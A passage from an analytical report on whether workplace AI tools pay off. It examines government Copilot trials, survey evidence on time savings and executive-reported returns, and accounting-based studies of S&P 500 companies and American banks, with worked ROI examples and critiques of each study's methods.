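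The 26-minute figure comes from one survey question. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range for their average daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the evaluators averaged the midpoints. There was no comparison group. The report advises readers to consult other research on how such savings translate into real impact.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 2,535 staff without Copilot as well as 1,716 with it. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But the department had taken no measurements before the trial, and it gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. Both groups also reported their own times. Users may have misjudged theirs because they liked the tool,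 and the comparison cannot correct for that.

The Department for Business and Trade also took part in the 20,000-person trial, and evaluators there asked whether staff had used Copilot's output. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time as a loss if staff had not used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. The table gives average hours saved per task, from the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

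| Task | As staff reported it | Counting unused output as a loss | Also counting extra tasks as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Research summaries | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The last column probably overcorrects, because it counts every extra task as worthless, and some may have been useful. Even so, the reported savings on data analysis and brainstorming shrink by more than two thirds.

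The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and wrote better summaries. They also made slides faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. They were slower and less accurate in Excel, although diary-keepers had reported some of their largest time savings on data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of these results.

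The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and staff without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the work of colleagues who had it. This does not show that productivity failed to rise, because tracing saved time through to output was not a key aim of the evaluation and the evaluators collected little data on it. None of the three trials measured what the government gained from the time saved.

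### Where the saved time goes

An employee who saves an hour can use it to do more of the same work, or better work. The hour can also go into checking the AI's output, tasks that did not exist before, or a longer break.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Among chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks (people could give more than one answer). So idleness does not seem to be the main reason saved time fails to become money, unless people are reluctant to admit to it.

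However, the "other tasks" that users at the Department for Work and Pensions mentioned included project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. Such work may be more valuable than drafting emails, but nobody estimated how much it was worth.

Some of the new work exists only because of AI. In Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, 17% to 18% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved reviewing output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting chatbots into the workplace. Some of this work may bring benefits later, but for now it takes up some of the time that the tools save. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, and so had saved no time with one, one in ten reported new work because of chatbots, largely monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

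When AI speeds up one stage of work, unfinished work can also pile up at the next. Suppose programmers finish 100 pull requests a week and their colleagues can review 110. If AI raises the programmers' output by 50%, to 150, customers get only 10% more changes, and the review queue grows by 40 pull requests each week.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept the review queue from growing by relying on automated review, while human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that the lighter review did little immediate harm. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports less reassuring data from the software analytics company Faros AI. Among 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer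 and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains. A count of merged pull requests does not include the cost of fixing those bugs.

If saved time became money, it might show up in pay or working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They found no effect on earnings or hours through December 2024, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had the same trends in employment and total wages as those that did not.

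An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated the average time saving at 3%, or 1.2 hours in a 40-hour week, and found that little of any gain reached workers' pay. Savings that small were unlikely to have a large effect on earnings.

In the Danish study, employers did not, on average, save much on wages, because neither employment nor wage bills fell. They could still have gained from extra output or better quality, and would have kept that gain, since pay did not rise. The researchers could not check this because their data on company finances stopped in 2022. The records on pay and hours also end before coding agents came into wide use.

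### The realised share

The realised share is the part of saved time that becomes extra output, better quality or lower cost. The running example has so far put it at 100%. It enters the calculation as a multiplier:

benefits = hours saved × value per hour × realised share

If the firm turns one quarter of the 48,000 hours saved into money earned or saved, benefits fall from $2.4 million to $600,000. With costs of $1.2 million, ROI is ($600,000 − $1,200,000) ÷ $1,200,000, or −50%, even though the tool's performance and staff satisfaction haven't changed.

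| Realised share | Benefits | ROI on full first-year costs | ROI if the firm counts only licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,400,000 | 100% | 567% |
| 75% | $1,800,000 | 50% | 400% |
| 50% | $1,200,000 | 0% | 233% |
| 25% | $600,000 | −50% | 67% |
| 10% | $240,000 | −80% | −33% |

The firm breaks even at a realised share of 50% in the first year and 28% in the second, when costs fall to $680,000. One quarter is an assumption, not a typical value. Companies rarely measure the share, but the studies so far give no reason to assume it is close to 100% in ordinary office work. A manager who counts only licence costs would report a profit at one quarter and see no reason to investigate.

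The share depends largely on what the firm does with the time. An hour a week is 12 minutes a day, which is too little to send anyone home early or cancel a shift, but across 1,000 people it adds up to 25 full-time jobs. If the firm reorganised the work so that it could leave six posts empty when people resigned, it would save about $576,000 a year, a realised share of about one quarter. To get the full $2.4 million from lower costs alone, it would have to do without all 25 jobs.

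Extra output can be worth more than the wage. A consultancy that charges clients $150 for an hour of work that costs it $50 would break even by selling about 17% of the saved hours, provided clients want them. If they don't, and the consultancy bills by the hour, finishing the same work faster reduces its income.

To estimate the share, a firm has to measure time and output together. Suppose an insurer's claims team saves an hour per person in a 40-hour week. If all that time went into claims, a team that used to settle 100 a week would settle between two and three more. If it settles 0.6 more than a similar team without the tool, the realised share is about a quarter. Normal weekly variation can easily hide a difference that small, so the insurer would need many teams or many months of data. It would also have to check that the extra claims were settled correctly and that the payments department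 could keep up.

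## What executives report, and why the surveys disagree

Few companies measure saved time and output together, so researchers and consultancies often ask managers what they think AI has brought in. The results of five large surveys published in 2026 differ widely.

Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran the most favourable survey with the market research firm GBK Collective. In it, 80% of leaders at large American companies reported a positive return on AI, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that only 37% of respondents credited AI with any positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, found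 that 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. Nearly 4,500 chief executives answered that survey, according to Futurism.

The other two surveys come from economists. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect on labour productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used a survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta to ask financial executives how much AI had changed several measures of performance.

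In the table, words in quotation marks come from the questionnaire, and the other questions are paraphrases.

| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Respondents | Dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton and GBK | University centre and research firm; one study leader runs an AI consultancy | 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies | Published October 2026 | How positive is the return on AI investment? | 80% of leaders positive, 28% strongly positive |
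| McKinsey | Sells AI consulting | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Has AI contributed to EBIT, and how much? | 37% some positive effect, about 6% "high performers" |
| PwC | Sells AI consulting | Nearly 4,500 chief executives | Published January 2026 | Has AI raised revenue or lowered costs? | 56% neither |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Central banks and universities | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | How has AI affected "the volume of sales per employee in your business" over three years? | 89% no effect |
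| Baslandze and colleagues | University and two Federal Reserve Banks | 734 US financial executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | How much did AI change output per worker, revenue and employment in 2025? | Output per worker up 1.8% as reported, 0.6% as implied by revenue and employment |

Some of the people behind these surveys have a stake in AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’* that Jeremy Korst, who helps lead the Wharton study, is a partner at GBK and founded an AI consultancy, and that his co-leader, Prasanna Tambe, is on sabbatical doing economic research at OpenAI. These interests don't make the results wrong. McKinsey's flat 37% is poor publicity for its AI business, although it does give companies a reason to hire consultants to raise it.

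### How one firm could answer all five

The results conflict less than they seem to, because respondents answered different questions. Suppose staff at the example firm spend three quarters of the time they save on work that the firm used to buy from contractors, so its realised share is 75%. The firm saves $1.8 million at a first-year cost of $1.2 million, so its ROI is 50%. Its sales stay at $200 million and its headcount at 1,000, and its EBIT is $20 million. An executive there could truthfully give all of these answers.

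| Survey | Truthful answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton and GBK | The return is 50% | Positive |
| McKinsey | AI added $600,000, or 3% of EBIT | Some effect, but below the 5% needed to be a high performer |
| PwC | Costs are lower | A gain |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Sales per employee are the same | No effect |
| Baslandze and colleagues, reported gain | Each employee gets about 2% more work done | A gain of between 1% and 5% |
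| Baslandze and colleagues, implied gain | Revenue and employment are the same | Zero |

The low price of AI makes such combinations more likely. In the Duke and Federal Reserve survey, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026. At the example firm, where each employee costs $96,000, a gain worth less than 0.3% of payroll would cover that spending. A gain of 0.6% would be worth more than twice the spending, yet an executive asked about productivity could still reasonably tick "no effect", because productivity compares the gain with the whole firm's output rather than with its AI spending, as ROI does.

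### Why the percentages differ

McKinsey's survey gives the clearest evidence that the results depend on the question asked, because the same people answered several versions of it. Among respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had improved their productivity. When McKinsey asked about the organisation's EBIT, 37% reported a positive effect. About 6% both attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its value "significant". The sponsor, the dates and nearly all the respondents are the same for all three figures, so they cannot explain the fall from 80% to 6%.

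Part of that fall comes from how large a gain has to be to count. Wharton's figure drops from 80% to 28% when only strongly positive returns are included. Knowledge at Wharton quotes one speaker as saying that the 2025 edition of the study gives "a very good sense for the vibe", which is a fair description of the ratings, since a leader can call a return positive without having calculated it. But the ratings reflect more than enthusiasm. In the 2026 edition, the share of managers and more senior staff who felt excited about AI fell eight points to 51%, as Lichtenberg reports, yet four in five still rated the return positive.

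AI can produce gains in one department without a visible effect on the company's profit. Tinkoff and colleagues found that even respondents who saw no effect on EBIT reported financial gains in particular business functions. In supply chain management, 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI there said it had lowered costs, but most of them put the saving at 10% or less. A chief executive might not notice a saving of that size that a supply chain manager would.

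So it matters who answers. Wharton's "leaders" include managers and directors as well as vice-presidents and top executives, so some may be rating projects they chose or run. PwC asked only chief executives. Most respondents to the British and American surveys that Yotzov and colleagues used are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who see the company's accounts but may know little about how the work gets done.

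Surveys disagree on whether executives or employees are more positive about AI. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to American employees, who estimated that AI had raised sales per worker at their employers by 0.49% over three years, twice the American executives' estimate of 0.24%. In the Wharton survey, leaders were more positive: 73% said AI had significantly changed workflows, compared with 58% of entry-level and mid-level employees, according to Business Wire. The 2026 edition was the first to include those employees (Knowledge at Wharton, *2026 AI Adoption Report*, 2026), so the 80% describes only the leaders among the 1,416 respondents.

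The way organisers recruit respondents also affects the results. The Atlanta Fed and Bank of England surveys don't pay respondents, and staff confirm executives' identities by phone before adding them to the panel. Yotzov and colleagues contrast this with paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups, in which earlier research found that up to 80% of respondents could be impostors. That finding is a general warning and isn't evidence about Wharton's or McKinsey's respondents. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world output. This corrects for overrepresented countries, but not for the possibility that people who have had success with AI are more willing to respond.

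Large firms are also overrepresented in some samples. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and Wharton surveyed only large companies. Large firms report bigger effects. In the Duke and Federal Reserve survey, firms with at least 500 employees said AI added about 1.0% to their revenue in 2025, while smaller firms said about 0.5%. But firm size cannot explain much of the gap between 80% and 11%, because Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, so large employers already count for more in the 89%.

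The surveys may also disagree because some include firms that don't use AI, which naturally report no effect from it. Only 69% of the firms in *Firm Data on AI* used any, and the 89% appears to include the non-users. The paper gives that figure as a share of firms, not of users, and its British analyses of AI use and expected productivity gains draw on the same 2,793 firms, only 64% of which used AI.

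It is easy to see how much this could matter. Suppose every non-user answered "no effect". The 11% of firms that reported an effect would then all be among the 69% that used AI, so 16% of users would have seen an effect and 84% would not. The average gain would rise from 0.29% over three years to 0.42%. Removing non-users therefore makes the result slightly less bleak but leaves it far from Wharton's. The same calculation gives 12% of users in the United States and 36% in Australia, where the survey was the smallest of the four and its results are unweighted. (A February version of the paper, Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), gave the share of firms with no effect as "over 80%", so both figures are in circulation.)

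McKinsey seems to leave non-users out of at least one figure, the 6% share of high performers. The 92 high performers it counted are 6% of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations use AI, but 5% of all 1,719 respondents. Its weighting by country could also explain the difference.

The surveys' different dates explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, and many of their firms had used AI for only part of that time. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025 alone. A survey from late 2026 could therefore find larger effects. But between 2025 and 2026, the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, while the share who reported an effect on EBIT didn't change.

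Of the differences between the surveys, the form of the question appears to matter most and the denominator least. Confirming this would take an experiment in which a random half of one sample rated their ROI and the other half estimated the change in sales per employee.

### Reported and implied gains

The Duke and Federal Reserve survey comes closest to that experiment, because its organisers asked the same executives about productivity in two ways. Of the 734 responses, 602 came from a standing panel of finance chiefs between 11 November and 8 December 2025. The other 132 came from members of a financial executives' association, companies linked to the Nasdaq stock exchange, and Duke alumni. The response rate was 24% for the whole panel and 45% for those who had taken part in the previous two years, according to Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence,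 Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026). The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

Most of these firms had spent little on AI. About 59% had invested in it in 2025, and the most common reason the others gave for not investing was that the technology seemed immature. Large firms expected subscriptions, services and training to make up 54% of their AI spending in 2026, and small firms expected 65%. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that, because firms mostly rent AI this way, only about 15% of the productivity gain executives expected for 2026 would come from giving each worker more capital to work with.

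The executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025. Their answer is the reported productivity gain. They also estimated how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and from those two answers the researchers calculated the implied productivity gain:

implied gain = AI-attributed revenue growth − AI-attributed employment growth

Productivity here means revenue per worker, so for small changes, its growth is roughly revenue growth minus employment growth. If an executive thinks AI raised revenue by 2% and cut employment by 1%, that implies revenue per worker rose by about 3%.

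| | Reported gain | Implied gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, executives' estimates | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.2 points |
| 2026, executives' expectations | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.2 points |

Although these averages are positive, the median was zero on both measures in 2025. Between a quarter and a half of the firms reported a gain in output per worker, but no more than a quarter had an implied gain. The averages also include the 41% of firms that had not invested. If those firms gained nothing, the average gain among investors would be about 3.1% reported and 1.0% implied, so the reported gain would still be about three times the implied one.

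Executives attributed almost no change in employment to AI in 2025, so the implied gain is nearly all extra revenue. Extra revenue brings extra costs, so the gain is not the return on AI spending. At the example firm, 0.6% of sales is $1.2 million. If the firm spends 60 cents on materials, delivery and other costs for each extra dollar of sales, it keeps $480,000. It spent $1.2 million on AI, so its ROI would be −60%. The measure can also understate the return, because it misses savings on anything other than employees, such as the contractors in the earlier example.

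### Delay, optimism and guesswork

Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gain is larger mainly because revenue takes time to respond and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. Employees may already be doing some tasks faster, while spending much of their time on experiments, set-up and learning that will bring in money later. The researchers point out that in all four broad sectors they studied, the reported gain for 2025 is close to the implied gain executives expected for 2026, as we'd expect if revenue lagged by about a year.

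A one-year delay would produce the numbers in the table. But the same numbers would appear if executives always gave answers 1.2 percentage points higher when asked about output than when asked about revenue, and always expected next year to be better than this one. Survey answers from the end of 2026 could help distinguish the two explanations. If revenue lags by a year, finance chiefs should then report that AI raised revenue per worker by about 1.8% that year. If they again say 0.6%, either the delay is longer or the output gains were smaller than executives reported.

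Until then, the case for a delay depends on how well executives can forecast. Baslandze and colleagues show that forecasts of revenue, prices and wages by finance chiefs on the Duke panel track what later happened. But while finance chiefs can check a revenue forecast against the accounts within a year, they can't use the accounts to check their estimate of AI's share of that revenue.

Forecasts about AI have a poorer record so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in the 2026 survey, 14% said it had contributed to a reduction. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Headcount is much easier to check than productivity, yet more than half of the expected reductions did not happen.

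The argument about quality is plausible but less reassuring to a company that wants a return. Better service brings in money if customers buy more of it or pay more for it. If competition forces companies to pass the whole benefit on to customers, executives would be right that output had improved, but revenue would not increase.

Optimism would also explain why executives reported the largest effects on the speed and accuracy of decisions and on output per worker, and the smallest on employment and costs. For 2026, large firms expected AI to improve decisions by 3.1% and reduce employment by 0.7%. A payroll department can count employees, but it is hard to see how a firm could measure a 3% gain in the speed or accuracy of its decisions. Executives' hopes are more likely to influence their answers when they have no records to consult. But a delay in AI's effects would produce the same pattern,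 since decisions can speed up before costs fall. Baslandze and colleagues list optimism and ambiguous questions among the limits of their data.

Some of the answers look like guesses. Firms that had invested in AI reported larger gains than those that had not, but among those that had invested, the gain rose only modestly with the amount spent. Cheap tools may provide most of the benefit, or many executives whose firms used any AI may have assumed it helped a little and chosen the lowest positive answer.

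Executives chose from wide ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%, and "little to no change", which they counted as zero. Suppose AI raised a firm's output per worker by 1.2% and its revenue by 0.8%. Its finance chief might choose "1 to 5%" for output and "little to no change" for revenue. The researchers would then record a difference of 3 percentage points, when the true difference was 0.4. They tried other ways of converting the ranges into numbers and got similar results, but no conversion can recover a small gain that an executive reported as "little to no change".

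The low realised share in office work suggests another explanation for the difference between reported and implied gains. If the example firm's staff save one hour in 40, its finance chief could reasonably say that output per worker had risen by 2.5%. But if the staff spend that hour on work that customers don't pay for, and nobody leaves, revenue and employment stay the same and the implied gain is zero. Unlike a difference caused by a delay, which would close in time, this one would last for as long as the firm organised its work in the same way.

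The wording of the question also seems to affect the answers. During the same winter, the American executives in *Firm Data on AI* estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.24% over three years, while finance chiefs on the Duke panel said it had raised output per worker by 1.8% in one year. The Atlanta Fed was involved in both surveys, though the firms, answer ranges and weighting differed. The implied gain of 0.6%, which is also based on sales, is much closer to the 0.24% estimate. Executives may think of reports, code and answered emails when asked about "output", but of customers when asked about "sales".

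One survey cannot show how much each of these explanations contributes to the 1.2 points. The implied gain is the better starting point for a company that wants to estimate its return, because it at least concerns money, but it is no more objective than the reported gain. The researchers took a finance chief's estimate of how much revenue AI had brought in, made without a comparison group, and subtracted a second estimate of the same kind. An executive who credits AI for a new product that would have sold just as well without it will overstate both measures. The true effect could be below 0.6%, or above 1.8% if executives overlook gains that employees make with their own tools.

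### Two comparisons from the Wharton survey

The press release for the Wharton study also offers advice on getting a strong return. Among those who measure AI by its effect on growth, 35% reported strongly positive ROI, compared with 13% of those who measure efficiency alone. The share was 50% among companies with one approved AI platform and 9% among companies still experimenting. A manager could easily read these figures as reasons to change the metric and settle on one platform.

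Neither comparison shows that the change would raise the return. Companies may standardise on one platform because their returns are already strong. Suppose that 28 of 100 companies have strong returns, as in the survey. Of those 28, 23 are so pleased with their tool that they standardise on it, and 23 of the other 72 standardise for unrelated reasons, such as security. Then 23 of the 46 companies with one platform (50%) have strong returns, compared with 5 of the 54 without one (9%). These percentages match Wharton's, although the platform raised no company's return in this invented example.

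Companies that are still experimenting are also likely to be at an earlier stage. They are paying for set-up and for trials they will drop, and have had less time to benefit from the trials they keep. The example firm's ROI rises from 100% in its first year to 253% in its second only because it has finished paying for set-up. If it chose a single platform between the two years, the platform would appear to have more than doubled the return.

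The comparison between growth and efficiency has a different weakness, because the choice of metric partly determines the result. Business Wire attributes the 35% and 13% to departments in one place and to companies in another. Sales and marketing teams probably measure growth more often than invoicing teams do, and McKinsey's respondents most often credited AI with extra revenue in marketing and sales. If the figures describe departments, the difference could therefore reflect where AI earns money, in which case a new metric would not help an invoicing team.

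Those who look only for efficiency may also overlook some of their gains. Suppose AI saves a sales team $50,000 of time and wins it $100,000 of extra profit, at a cost of $40,000. A manager who counts only the time saved calculates an ROI of 25%, while one who counts both gains calculates 275%. The second manager has a better measurement, but the team's results are the same. This is a good reason to measure growth as well as efficiency, but it doesn't show that measuring growth increases it.

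The Duke and Federal Reserve data show a similar pattern. Among firms that had invested in AI, those that considered product development an important reason for investing had an implied gain about 0.8 points higher in 2025, as did those that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs had no clear advantage. These findings offer only limited independent support for Wharton's result, because the implied gain is revenue minus employment, which captures extra sales from AI but not savings on contractors or materials.

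The press release also reports that 58% of companies with a designated chief AI officer had strong returns, compared with 24% of those that gave the job to an existing executive. But the success may have come first, since companies with large and successful AI programmes have more reason to create such a post. McKinsey's advice has the same problem. Nearly three quarters of its high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents, but McKinsey chose the high performers by their results and then looked at what they did. With only 92 high performers, a few unusual companies can also shift the percentages.

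A company could test whether a platform raises returns by introducing it in a random half of its departments. Researchers without that option could follow the same companies over time and check whether returns improved after each one standardised. Wharton's data don't allow this because, as Lichtenberg notes, each year's survey uses a new sample. McKinsey could start with the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, but if 6% of them are high performers, that group would contain only about 33 people.

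## Looking for returns in company accounts

A finance chief who credits AI with 2% of revenue is guessing what revenue would have been without it. Researchers can instead check whether profit or revenue per employee improved more at companies that adopted AI than at other companies. They still have to decide what counts as adoption and which companies make a fair comparison. Three studies from 2026 made these decisions differently. One found a large rise in profit, another found a large fall in profit, and the third found a moderate gain in productivity.

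### Comparing each company with its own past

The simplest method is to compare adopters with non-adopters in a single year, but this can mislead badly, as an invented example shows.

| | Profit margin, 2022 | Profit margin, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted AI in 2023 | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| Companies that did not | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| **Gap** | **4 points** | **5 points** | **+1 point** |

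In 2025 the adopters' margin is five points higher than the other companies', but it was already four points higher before they had AI. As with the insurer's two claims teams, we subtract the other companies' two-point rise from the adopters' three-point rise, which leaves a gain of one point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it is accurate if the adopters' margin would also have risen by two points without AI.

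When hundreds of companies adopt in different years, researchers do the same thing with a regression:

margin of a company in a given year = the company's own baseline + an effect common to all companies that year + the effect of its AI use + everything else

The baseline and the common effect are known as fixed effects. The baseline accounts for permanent differences between companies, such as a famous brand, and the common effect accounts for recessions and booms. Some researchers estimate a separate common effect for each sector, so they compare a software company only with other software companies in the same year.

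Most of the difficulty comes from other factors that affect the margin. If a company gets better managers in 2024, they may buy AI and also raise the margin in other ways, and the regression will attribute the whole improvement to AI. This is a form of selection bias, which arises when the companies that adopt AI would have done better or worse than the others even without it.

Companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared American listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, with those that did not. In 2024 the median buyer had revenue of $2.3 billion and the median non-buyer had $210 million. Companies with higher revenue per employee in one year were also more likely to adopt in the next, even after the researchers allowed for size and industry. A study that compared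 the two groups after adoption would therefore credit ChatGPT with an advantage the buyers already had.

Errors in measuring adoption usually do the opposite and make a real effect look smaller. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 4%, but half the companies a researcher counts as non-adopters use it without saying so. Average output per worker in the comparison group then rises by 2%, so the study finds a difference of only 2%.

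### Large American companies, 2016 to 2025

The most detailed attempt so far, Yu, Fleming and colleagues' *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), covers 510 companies from the S&P 500 index of large American firms. They measured adoption from annual filings, in which the law forbids materially false statements. They extracted the paragraphs that mention AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company's adoption from 1 to 5 for each year. They then used firm and year fixed effects to relate the scores to net margin (net income as a share of revenue) and revenue per employee.

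In the table, the shares cover all companies. The other figures cover only companies outside the technology sector and compare each level with level 1. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Level | What the filing describes | Share of companies, 2025 | Net margin | Net margin, allowing for sector trends | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
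| 1 | No current use of AI | 18% | – | – | – |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | 15% | −1.7 points | −1.6 points | −4.1%* |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes ("pilot") | 45% | −2.7 points* | −1.7 points | −4.3%* |
| 4 | AI in production, with financial results expected | 10% | +2.4 points | +3.2 points | −1.2% |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | 11% | +12.6 points* | +15.0 points* | −0.1% |

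Margins fall at the pilot stage and rise with deep integration, a pattern Yu and colleagues describe as a J-curve. They call these associations, not effects. In the technology sector there is no dip, and companies at level 5 had margins about 5 percentage points higher, or 2.6 points when the regression controls for sector trends.

The evidence for the dip is weaker than the evidence for the other half of the pattern. When the researchers compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip shrinks to 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the dip therefore seems to come from sectors that were going through a few bad years when their companies began pilots.

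The drop in margins is also too large for AI bills alone to explain. A typical company in the data has revenue of about $560,000 per employee, so 2.7% of revenue is about $15,000 per employee a year. Even at October 2026 rates, the top tenth of Ramp's customers paid just under $10,000 per employee a year for AI. Either staff time and disruption would have to account for the rest, or something other than AI lowered the margins.

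A few extreme results may also contribute. One company at level 3 had a net margin of −854% in one year, which alone lowers the average of all 975 level-3 records by 0.9 percentage points. The median margin was slightly higher at level 3 (12%) than at level 1 (11%), although these figures include technology companies.

The gain at level 5 is larger after allowing for sector trends. But only 19 companies outside technology had reached that level, and most had been there for no more than a year or two. The estimated gain is 12.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 21. For the example firm, with sales of $200 million, 12.6 points would be $25.2 million a year, which is more than its entire operating profit of $20 million and 21 times what it spends on AI. A few companies could have returns this large, but it would be remarkable if AI had produced them on average.

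There are more ordinary explanations. The companies that reached level 5 were expanding, and had about 20% more employees than expected given their own baseline and the year. Growing companies can spread rent, head-office salaries and other fixed costs over more sales, which raises margins with or without AI. Some companies adopt AI as part of a wider overhaul. FedEx, which scored 4 for 2024, said in its filing that AI was helping it carry out DRIVE, its company-wide cost-cutting programme. If FedEx's margin rises, no regression on annual accounts can separate the effect of AI from that of the other cuts.

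The scoring may also create some of the link. To get a 5, a company has to present AI as central to its financial performance. Executives are more likely to write that after a very good year than after a bad one, even if their use of AI is the same, so the score would partly measure profit.

With 19 companies, one or two can also change an estimate considerably. In the study by Yu and colleagues, stock-market value relative to assets appeared to be 23% lower at level 5. They traced much of that gap to Align Technology, which makes dental aligners, and the payroll software company Paycom. Both had lost market value for reasons that seemed unrelated to AI, and without them the gap fell to 13%. The researchers do not report the same check for margins.

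Filings also don't always reflect what companies do. Visa's score dropped from 4 in 2020 to 1 in 2021 and 2022, then rose to 5 in 2024. It is more likely that Visa's lawyers changed the text than that the company abandoned AI for two years. Apple scored 1 in every year, including 2025, when its phones already had AI features. Uber's score fell to 2 for 2024, yet in 2026 the company used up its annual AI budget within months.

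The scores agree well with other sources when averaged by industry. Their correlation is 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with Ramp's payment data for 2025. But averaging partly cancels out errors in individual companies' scores. Those errors remain in a regression with firm fixed effects, which relies entirely on changes in each company's own score.

Yu and colleagues conclude that AI integration has no meaningful link to revenue per employee. But they estimate that revenue per employee is about 4% lower at levels 2 and 3, with a difference close to zero at level 5. The true figure at level 5 could be anywhere from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 7%, so the estimate doesn't show that deep integration leaves productivity unchanged.

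### Ten American banks

Kikuchi (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Innovation Tax*, estimating that generative AI cut American banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. Return on equity is net income divided by the shareholders' stake in the bank. It averaged 10.8% in the data, so a typical bank would have lost about two fifths of its profit.

The method, synthetic difference-in-differences, refines the simple version. It weights the comparison banks so that their combined profits follow the adopters' profits as closely as possible before 2023. The estimate is how far the two groups' profits diverge afterwards. This helps when adopters' profits were already moving differently from the average bank's, but it requires enough banks. The study starts from 809 banks, but the 428-point estimate compares just 10 adopters with 36 others. To argue that small banks suffered more, Kikuchi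 splits these banks by size, which leaves six small adopters and four large ones.

A bank counts as an adopter from the first quarter in which its filing contains any term on a list. The list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", so a bank could qualify without using generative AI. Kikuchi reports similar results after excluding mentions in standard risk warnings.

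The timing is a bigger problem, because a quarter-by-quarter analysis shows that the adopters' return on equity was already 3.1 points lower than the comparison group's in the quarter before they first mentioned AI. It then improved by about 1.9 points. If adoption caused the fall, we'd expect it to come afterwards. Kikuchi suggests that the banks were paying for preparations before they disclosed anything. That's possible, but the same pattern would appear if banks with falling profits began to talk about AI to reassure their shareholders.

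Other events in early 2023 could also have made the groups diverge. Interest rates were rising fast, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in March, in the same quarter that Kikuchi treats as the start of the AI period. Banks that relied on cheap deposits suffered more than others, regardless of what they had written about ChatGPT.

The implied cost is hard to believe as well. Alongside the fall in return on equity, Kikuchi estimates a loss equal to 0.456% of assets. For the median bank in the data, with assets of $5.8 billion, that is about $26.5 million a year. Few banks of that size could have spent so much on generative AI in the first year after ChatGPT.

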